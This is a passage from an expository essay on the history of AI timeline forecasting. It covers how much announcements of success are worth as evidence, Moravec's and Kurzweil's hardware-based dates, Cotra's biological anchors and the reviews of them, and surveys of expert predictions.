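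Two of the speakers were much less worried. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected plenty of failures but enough successes to keep the funding going. When asked whether AI could lose support as speech research had in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil". DARPA's cuts in the late 1980s proved him far too confident. John McDermott (not Drew), who had built the R1 expert system, thought disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying as long as a fair share of the systems helped them.

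A member of the audience then asked for successful systems other than R1. John McDermott named three, but he hadn't worked on them and couldn't say how much money they saved, only that their users reportedly found them valuable. He knew more about several other systems at Digital Equipment Corporation, R1's owner. His honest answer shows how little even a leading expert could confirm about other people's successes.

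Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that people still feared an AI winter between 1993 and 1995. She says the main challenge then was to set a course for the field, which included predicting realistically what AI could contribute over the next ten years.

### What an announcement is worth as evidence

An observer can reasonably give little weight to an announcement without thinking the speaker is lying. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a research group has solved some major problem. Suppose also that groups that have solved it announce success 90% of the time, while groups that haven't still do so 30% of the time because they are mistaken, hopeful or in need of money. An announcement should then raise the observer's estimate from 5% to only about 14%.

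The observer could instead wait for a breakdown that specialists have checked. Suppose 70% of the groups that have solved the problem can produce one, compared with 3% of the others. The table applies these rates to 2,000 groups, of which 100 have solved the problem.

| What the group does | Successful groups (of 100) | Unsuccessful groups (of 1,900) | Chance that it has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
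| Announces success | 90 | 570 | 90 out of 660, or about 14% |
| Produces a breakdown that survives checking | 70 | 57 | 70 out of 127, or about 55% |

The announcement almost triples the observer's estimate, but that estimate was low to begin with. Successful groups are more likely to make an announcement than to produce a breakdown, but a breakdown is much better evidence because few unsuccessful groups can produce one.

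All these inputs are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. If lax checking lets 15% of the unsuccessful groups through, a breakdown raises the estimate only to about 20%. An observer who starts at 20% instead of 5% would reach 43% after an announcement and 85% after a checked breakdown. Two people who agree on how much evidence an announcement provides can therefore still disagree about whether to believe it.

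Similar announcements from several groups are weaker evidence than they seem. Three independent announcements that a problem had been solved would raise the probability that this was true from 5% to 59%. But groups that compete for the same investors tend to make announcements for the same reasons, so the second and third add little evidence.

### Why a breakdown is hard to fake

A breakdown gives specialists something to test, unlike an announcement. If a group says it has solved ambiguity in language, a linguist can try Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen and others like it. If the group names its method, other researchers can try to reproduce the result. HARPY's builders published its vocabulary, error rate and computing needs, so outsiders could also see its limits, such as the need to tune it for new speakers.

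To fake such an account, a group would have to mislead several kinds of specialist at once, because the people who check its claims about vision won't be the ones who check its claims about planning. It would also have to predict where its system should fail, and anyone with access could look for failures it had left out. Admitting to gaps also gives rivals and funders something to use against the group. A list of gaps is therefore more believable than a list of successes, though a group can still admit to small faults and leave out the worst one.

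This protection depends on somebody checking the breakdown. Otherwise, a group can fill it with parts that exist only on paper, as McDermott's researcher did with version II. The group can also leave out a subproblem that nobody has noticed, and specialists in the listed subproblems may not spot the omission. A breakdown is therefore better evidence that particular parts work than that they together make up general intelligence. Experiments have separately tested whether breaking a judgement into parts makes people's forecasts more accurate.

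### Funding and distance

Winston's remark suggests one reason unsuccessful groups announce success so often. A group that needs money benefits from promising a lot now, and any embarrassment comes years later, perhaps to somebody else.

Predictions from funded projects can be too optimistic even when researchers are honest, because funders may favor the shortest estimate. Suppose five laboratories estimate that a problem will take 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 years, and a funder gives the money to the one that estimated 8. If the average of 13 years is right, the winning estimate is five years too short. When the project runs late, the funder may conclude that the researchers exaggerated.

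The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described another influence in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. He suggested that the people who produce technical knowledge are fairly uncertain about it, because they know how many doubtful judgements went into it. People who are committed to the technology but only use the results are more certain. Uncertainty is high again among people further away, who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because the committed users are at the low point on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

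The 1984 conference fits this pattern well. McCarthy, who had worked on common sense for nearly thirty years, said the work might take another century, while salesmen downstairs claimed to have already built a better brain. Schank described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

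Herbert Simon in 1957 and Minsky in 1967 don't fit this pattern, because they were as close to the work as anyone and were very confident. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped create expert systems, was also very confident, but he founded companies to sell them, so we can't tell from his case how much his closeness to the work affected his views and how much money did. Working on a technology doesn't seem to be enough to make people cautious. They may also need to have tried the next step and failed, as Schank had.

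### How strong the evidence for the habit is

There is little direct evidence that experienced researchers discount announcements more than other people do, or that a breakdown changes their minds. Most of it comes from statements by a few prominent people. Drew McDermott told the 1984 audience that there was "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than about four years, but he didn't say how he knew or how many felt it. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that older researchers realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been far too fast. Some of them later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered MIT's laboratory as booming in 1974, but said that a few years later the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations.

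These accounts agree, but they come from people who had a reason to talk about disappointment. A panel on the dark ages of AI was likely to attract worried speakers, though two of its members expected things to go fairly well. Academics also had a reason to warn against commercial hype, since companies were hiring their students. None of this testimony compares veterans with newcomers. A proper test would show both groups the same claim, with and without a checked breakdown, and ask each person how likely it was to be true.

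If unsuccessful groups often announce success and seldom produce breakdowns that survive checking, researchers have good reason to discount announcements, even if most veterans never learned to.

### What the habit can hide

The main objection is that people who always discount claims will also miss real advances. In the table, 30 of the 100 successful groups never produce a breakdown that passes, so an observer who ignored every group without one would miss them. That might be acceptable for someone choosing investments, but not for someone preparing for a dangerous technology.

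The habit is also least reliable when researchers can't explain why their method works. Engineers could list an expert system's rules, but they may not be able to say how a neural network recognises speech, even when they can show that it does. Companies also keep methods secret for commercial reasons. If only 20% of successful groups could produce an acceptable breakdown, instead of 70%, a group without one would have about a 4% chance of having succeeded, rather than 1.6%. That is only slightly below the 5% the observer started with. A missing breakdown is therefore only weak evidence of failure when a method is secret or poorly understood, though outsiders can still test what the system does.

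Scepticism can also turn into a refusal to count anything as success. Minsky told his tutorial audience in Austin that "whenever we understand something, we become contemptuous of it." Schank, in *Where's the AI*, described a "gee whiz" view that AI means getting a machine to do something people didn't think a machine could do. By that definition, a success stops being AI once people are used to it, so the field will always seem to fail, whatever it achieves.

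Useful work continued while AI was out of fashion. *Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine report on the association's 1994 conference, described an experimental reading coach that children said they preferred to a real teacher. It also reported good results from fully automatic translation of restricted texts such as company manuals. Neither was close to general AI, but anyone who had stopped following the field after the expert-system boom would have missed them.

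The discount also needs revising when the record changes. If unsuccessful groups announced success only 10% of the time instead of 30%, an announcement would raise the probability from 5% to about 32%. People who became sceptical in the 1970s or 1980s could easily keep applying the old rate. The 2019 blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* said that the panel's remarks described the feelings of many AI researchers at that time. Within a few years, the measured abilities of AI systems were rising faster than most forecasters expected.

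The calculation justifies responding less to announcements than to checked results, but not ignoring them. In the example, an announcement still nearly triples the estimated probability of success, which is a good reason to ask for the details. A test result that outsiders have confirmed shouldn't be discounted like an announcement, even if the company announces both on the same day.

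## Dates derived from computing power

Some forecasters calculated a date for human-level machines instead of just announcing one. They estimated the brain's computing power and how fast computers were getting cheaper, then worked out when a machine that powerful would be affordable. Anyone can check each step of such a calculation, but it predicts only when the hardware will be affordable, and a human-level machine also needs software.

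### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used three steps.

1. Estimate the brain's computing power. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.
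2. Extrapolate the price of computing. By his figures, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.
3. Read off the year in which $1,000 buys a brain's worth. Moravec's answer was some time before 2030. He set the price that low because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do.

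The first step, estimating the brain's computing power, is rough. Going by Moravec's dimensions for the retina, the brain could be as little as 30,000 times the retina's size. He also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible.

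The date changes less with this estimate than one might expect. In Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 Apple laptop from 1999 runs at just over 500 MIPS, or about 300 MIPS for $1,000. The table starts from 300 MIPS and shows when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has.

| Doubling time | Brain = 10^13 | Brain = 10^14 | Brain = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2014 | 2017 | 2021 |
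| 18 months | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 |
| 24 months | 2029 | 2036 | 2042 |

A tenfold increase in computing power takes 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by five years if computing power doubles every 18 months. An error in the doubling time matters more. In the middle column, a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 makes the date 19 years later.

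Moravec's hardware date looks good in 2026. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $999, does about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, a little over half his target. It does far more at the low precision that neural networks can use. The comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because a graphics card is fast only on work that it can split into many similar pieces, while he was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer.

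### How his date moved

Moravec had done a similar calculation more than twenty years earlier, and it failed badly. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) multiplied 40 billion neurons by 1,000 changes of state a second and concluded that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. Computing power close to that of a PDP-10 cost $1,000 at the time, so enough to match the brain would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, bringing the cost to $1 million by 1986.

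His own chart showed prices falling only tenfold every five years. He assumed that the price of mass-produced processors would fall faster, but by his later account a typical workstation of the mid-1980s cost $10,000 and was about as fast as a PDP-10. A million of them would have cost $10 billion, ten thousand times his forecast. Bare processors would have been cheaper than whole workstations, but not nearly cheap enough to meet the forecast.

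In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his predictions changed. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he began basing it on the retina. It reached 10^14 in the 1990s, when he scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. His predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. At 18 months per doubling, the hundredfold rise in the estimate accounts for ten years of that delay, and cutting the computer's target price from $1 million to $1,000 accounts for another fifteen. Most of the rest arose because in 1976 he expected prices to fall faster than they did.

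By the late 1990s, Hans Moravec no longer expected general AI to arrive as soon as hardware matched the brain's computing power. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power.

### Waltz, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

David Waltz, a computer scientist, worked for a company that built computers with up to 65,536 processors. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988), he estimated that $20 million bought about a four-millionth of the brain's processing power. If computers got a thousand times faster every decade, a goal of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, $20 million would buy enough to match the brain's processing power by 2012. Enough memory would take until about 2017.

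His processing date was too early. His figure for the brain comes to about 7 × 10^19 bits a second. If each calculation handles 64 bits, the first publicly ranked supercomputer to reach roughly that speed was Frontier, in Tennessee, in 2022, ten years after his date. It cost about $600 million.

Waltz expected general AI later than 2017. He thought the hardware might be the easiest part, that the science and software would take until "well beyond 2017", and that the finished machine might then need twenty years to grow up, as people do. He also thought that the rule-based methods of his day would never scale, and that an intelligent machine would have to learn much of its structure from experience. That forecast was better than his dates, although he doubted that one large, randomly connected network could learn to organise a whole mind, and today's language models do start from random weights.

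In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a stronger claim than predicting general AI. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that clearly surpassed people in all areas. But Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

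Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are the best known of this kind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second for the brain. This was 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^16, kept his 2029 date for human-level AI, and predicted that the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence, would come in 2045.

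Kurzweil's predicted date for the hardware was wrong. The 2025 graphics card is almost 200 times too slow to reach 10^16 operations per second in ordinary arithmetic, and several times too slow at very low precision. He may have been too confident about the trend. In *Turing's Prophecy* he claims that computing power has doubled every 18 months for more than a century, but Moravec's data show a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, or one doubling every four years.

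Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test looks much better, because judges in Jones and Bergen's study have already picked a machine as the human more often than they picked the real person. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has tougher rules than that study, including two-hour interviews.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging forecasters like Kurzweil on their partial predictions, because those can be checked before general AI arrives. In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and reported that 86% of 147 were correct or essentially correct. Armstrong then had volunteers grade the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they found only a little over half true or mostly true. In 2020, he had volunteers grade the book's predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half false. Many of these predictions concerned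 consumer technology, so they are weak evidence about Kurzweil's date for general AI, but the gap between the two gradings for 2009 is a good reason to have other people grade forecasters' predictions.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, took the idea of exponential growth from Kurzweil's 1999 book. In 2011 he gave 2028 as his expected date for human-level AI and 2025 as the most likely year. In 2023 he still gave about even odds of reaching it by 2028. The year he thought most likely has passed, but it is too early to judge the forecast before 2028.

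### Does the method come with the hardware?

Armstrong and Sotala call the crudest version of this argument "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguish progress by *grind*, meaning lots of work and money, from progress by *insight*, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out late but not absurdly late, even though making them is creative work. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. AI is harder still, because nobody knows which insights are missing. Forecasters who calculate a date from hardware assume that AI needs only grind, so they first have to show that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

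Moravec heard this objection at the start. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in John McCarthy's files and presumably by him, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. It also suggests that if speed was the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision very slowly. By his own figures, a PDP-10 needed about 160,000 seconds, or two days, to process one image as fully as a person does, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

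This is a strong argument, because slow hardware can explain why a program takes a long time to produce an answer, but not why it never produces one. Moravec's best reply is that researchers find methods by trial and error. If each trial takes two days, they can try only a few ideas. With more power, they could compare many and improve the best ones. He attributed the failures of the early decades to a lack of growth in the computing power used for AI. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and laboratories bought cheaper machines. Once that power began to rise, programs that learned from examples started to beat hand-coded ones at reading print and recognising speech.

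Faster computers don't help if nobody knows what to run on them. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that simulating every neuron in the brain would take up to 10^17 operations a second, and calculated that supercomputers would reach that speed between about 2015 and 2024. A Chinese machine came close in 2016, but there was still no working simulation of a human brain, because nobody had a detailed enough description of one. Bostrom had stated explicitly that a simulation would need such a description.

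Progress since 2012 favours Moravec's view. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with methods that were mostly decades old. Researchers then found that larger networks, trained with more data and more computing, kept improving at a fairly predictable rate. They still needed new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But a large field produces many ideas, and their combined effect can be as steady as that of routine work. Legg expected something like this because he thought growing amounts of data and cheap computing would make it rewarding to find algorithms that could use them.

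This reply applies to the problems that scaling has solved so far, but a remaining problem may still need a rare insight. Long-term memory could be such a problem, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for it in 2025.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated the computing needed to *train* a mind, which is much more than the computing needed to *run* one, the quantity Moravec had estimated. She was forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

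Nobody knew how much training such a system would take, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors:

- the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood;
- the computing that, as *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains, all animals with neurons have done throughout evolution;
- a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes;
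- a network about as powerful as a brain, with separate versions for tasks on which it would get feedback after seconds or only after as long as years.

She gave each anchor a weight, combined them, and estimated when someone could afford that much training. The answer depended on how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Her median date was in the early 2050s, but in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

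Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the brain's computing power can't be used to estimate what a machine built on different principles would need, so averaging several such guesses doesn't help. He also expected people to look hard for better methods and, if existing ones would take until the 2050s, to find one sooner.

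### What the reviews found

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra got most of the hard parts right. She correctly expected progress to come mainly from more computing, and her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Her big mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make each unit of computing about 30% more effective every year, when the real figure was about 200%.

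Cotra's main source for how fast algorithms improve was a study of image recognition. By 2019, according to the study, researchers could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with a forty-fourth of the computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task nobody has done yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

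In 2020 the largest AI models were about twelve orders of magnitude short of the computing power her anchors suggested. Astral Codex Ten puts combined growth at 3.6 times a year in the original forecast and 10.7 times a year in reality.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Correct the growth in computing only | 4.7 times | 18 |
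| Correct algorithmic progress only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Correct both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the first row suggests because she didn't assume constant growth, but almost all of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Using the unadjusted image-recognition figure, about 68% a year, would have closed less than half of the gap, so her cautious adjustment contributed less to it than the evidence she started from. In 2025 the analyst John Crox did a fuller recalculation with a later version of the model and got 2030.

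The strange anchors had less effect on the result. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) treats this as a sign that the estimates no longer reflected reality. Alexander's review had argued that these anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out, and the result barely changes if only the estimates for a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days are kept. That argument supports the result but doesn't justify the method, since a forecaster can't count on absurd estimates cancelling out.

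The reviews also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Since 2024, companies have improved their models partly by letting them work longer on each question (test-time compute). *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and says that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computing as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used a hundred times more than the last. That tenfold figure rests on a chatbot's estimate. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count, and one commenter points out that letting a model work for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Either way, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's, but it is much easier to be right about a date falling before the 2050s than about the specific year.

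Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complains that the thirty-year median guided Open Philanthropy's funding. A commenter who had worked at a research centre funded by the foundation agrees that this was roughly its view in 2020, but doubts that it changed many technical grants, because people prefer to prepare for the early dates, when their work can make more difference. The commenter calls the approach "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches", and says the date was late mainly because the model left out how AI would speed up AI research. This omission explains less than the error in algorithmic progress. When Tom Davidson added the effect to the model in 2023, the median moved only from 2053 to 2043.

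All these reviewers call Cotra's date wrong, although the 2050s are decades away. They are comparing her forecast with newer forecasts, and only her inputs have been checked against real data. The most useful criticism may come from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, who noticed that she used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Her model gave dates as early as the median forecast of 2026 a chance of under 10%, and it would have given them a higher chance if she had used ranges.

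## What surveys of experts and collections of forecasts show

Cotra's predicted date depended heavily on one person's guess about algorithms, and that guess was far off. Asking many experts should cancel out individual mistakes, but not mistakes they all share. The result also depends on who answers and how the question is worded.

### The early panels

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published a study that used the Delphi method. Experts filled in a questionnaire separately, saw a summary of the group's answers, and could then revise their own. This let them learn from each other without the most senior person dominating. One panel considered automation, and its record was mixed, as four of its forecasts show.

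| Forecast | Panel's middle date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers look up legal information | 1970s | The Lexis legal database went on sale in 1973 |
| Computers translate languages with correct grammar | 1970s | Translation of general text stayed clumsy until the neural networks of the 2010s |
| Robots widely do chores such as housework and refuse collection | Late 1980s | Apart from robot vacuum cleaners, few homes have one even now |
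| A machine reads standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | About 1990 | No program of that time came close |

Looking up legal texts takes storage and word matching, which engineers already understood in 1964. The other three tasks needed language, vision or general reasoning, and the forecasts for them were off by decades, much like forecasts of general AI. The panel's milestone forecasts were therefore more accurate than forecasts of general AI only where people already knew how to do the task.

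The IQ forecast was also better than its reputation. The panel answered a question that specified a test and a score, but Gordon and Helmer left both out of their summary of the world in 2000, which refers vaguely to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines."

In 1972 Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who later argued with Lighthill, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked them when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that.

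So 59% chose a period that had ended by 2022, and on most definitions they were wrong. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median was about 2014, which is too early but far more cautious than Simon's twenty years. Only about a quarter of respondents would have accepted his prediction. The famous quotations of the 1960s are a poor guide to what most researchers thought, at least by 1972. Some respondents may have become cautious only after the disappointments of the previous decade, but nobody had surveyed them earlier. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were, so a respondent who chose "20 to 50 years" might have been nearly certain or just guessing.

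In 1973 Oscar Firschein and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute published Michie's results in a more readable form, along with forecasts for individual products, such as a robot tutor and a robot chauffeur. Separate forecasts can show that an expert is optimistic about cars but pessimistic about teaching, which a single date for human-level intelligence would hide.

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the timing of human-level AI until 2005. For the years in between, the evidence of what experts expected has to come from predictions that individuals chose to publish.

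### Ninety-five published dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong had reduced each timeline to a single year. He saw little need to adjust the dates of predictions about partial or superintelligent AI, because the collection had about as many of each.

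They expected the forecasts to be poor before looking at them. Research on expertise finds that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's rain. A person who forecasts general AI usually does so only once or twice, and may die before the outcome is known. The forecasts were as scattered as this suggests. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were after 2100.

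Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose. One is the Maes–Garreau law, named by the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly in 2007, which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years of the expected death, so the forecasts did not fit the law.

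The other explanation is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, which is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away to avoid embarrassment. This explanation fit the forecasts better. Of the 62 forecasts that the paper attributed to experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts, so more than a third of all 95 fell within a ten-year band. This clustering doesn't show that forecasters were protecting their careers, since twenty years is also a convenient round number.

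The paper also reported that the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and presented this as a hint that newer forecasts had the same faults. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 42 years ahead. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to be mostly short-range ones, regardless of how good their methods were.

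The most widely repeated finding was that the forecasts of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, found that this came from misreading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, and one of these, labelled "expert authority", was ticked for 62 predictions, exactly the number of experts in the paper.

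An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore be classed as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could be classed as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, was in the expert group. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general AI, was in the non-expert group. Five people, including I. J. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

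Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by what the forecasters did for a living.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, people working on general AI picked the near dates twice as often as other AI researchers did, though the numbers in each group are small. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it could succeed soon. The data can't separate these explanations. The corrected results no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates people predict, but they don't show that expertise makes those dates more accurate.

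Even with better labels, the collection would still draw mostly on a few groups of people. Muehlhauser looked at an edited version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of the first two groups read and argued with each other, so their forecasts are much less independent than a chart with 65 dots suggests. Such a chart also has almost no forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s, so it doesn't show sixty years of opinion from the whole field.

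### Asking the whole field

A survey can reach people who would never publish a forecast. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.

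Grace and her collaborators have used the stricter definition since 2016. They survey researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and ask mostly the same questions each time, which makes their surveys the best record of how opinion has changed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 but which was not published until September 2026.

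| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) here covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL) covers every occupation. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey, but the difference is too small to matter.

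AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected its answers between June and August 2022, and the next round took place in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between, and they are the more obvious reason for the thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023. Some of the drop could also come from asking different people, because the two earliest surveys went to researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the later ones covered six publication venues.

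In 2016 respondents thought HLMI was 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. Eight years had passed, so a group whose opinion hadn't changed would have said 37. In the later rounds, the predicted date kept moving earlier. People who use all their evidence should move their dates earlier about as often as later. One big revision might be bad luck, but a run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that researchers were slow to take in what they had already seen. Moravec's and Good's dates, by contrast, kept moving later.

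Response rates were low, so people with unusual opinions may have been more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues compared groups of researchers in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about bias by seniority or region, but those who answered could still hold different opinions from people of the same seniority and region who didn't. Portfolio also reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. These researchers have seen the newest systems but also have the strongest financial reasons to be optimistic, so it is unclear whether including more of them would have made the predicted dates more accurate.

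### Why similar questions get answers decades apart

In the 2024 survey, the even-odds date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the date for machines being able to do every task (HLMI). This gap is almost three times the change in the HLMI date since 2016. Every round of the survey has shown a gap, and in 2022 it was more than a century.

The question about FAOL told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless describes FAOL as needing "economic deployment" as well as capability. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and considered adoption. That would explain part of the gap if they thought machines might be able to do all jobs long before anyone puts them to work.

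The lead-up to the questions also differed. Respondents who got the FAOL version began by estimating dates for several occupations, including surgeon, and naming one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. Respondents who got the HLMI version went straight to "every task", which is easy to picture as a long list of small things that computers are getting better at. Thinking about a hard job first probably leads people to give later dates.

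In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual had to hold both views. Random assignment also means the gap probably came from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups.

Smaller changes of wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents for the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20. Respondents tend to give later dates when the years are fixed, although a person with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both questions. This may be because asking for the number of years suggests that HLMI is coming, while asking for the probability makes it easier to answer that HLMI is unlikely.

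The headline dates depend on how the analysts combine the answers. In 2023 they fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The even-odds date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which may differ from the typical respondent's own date. Suppose five people give HLMI a 5%, 10%, 40%, 95% and 100% chance by some year. The average is 50%, but the middle person's answer is only 40%. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median individual answer of 100 years for FAOL, but about 120 years from the combined curve.

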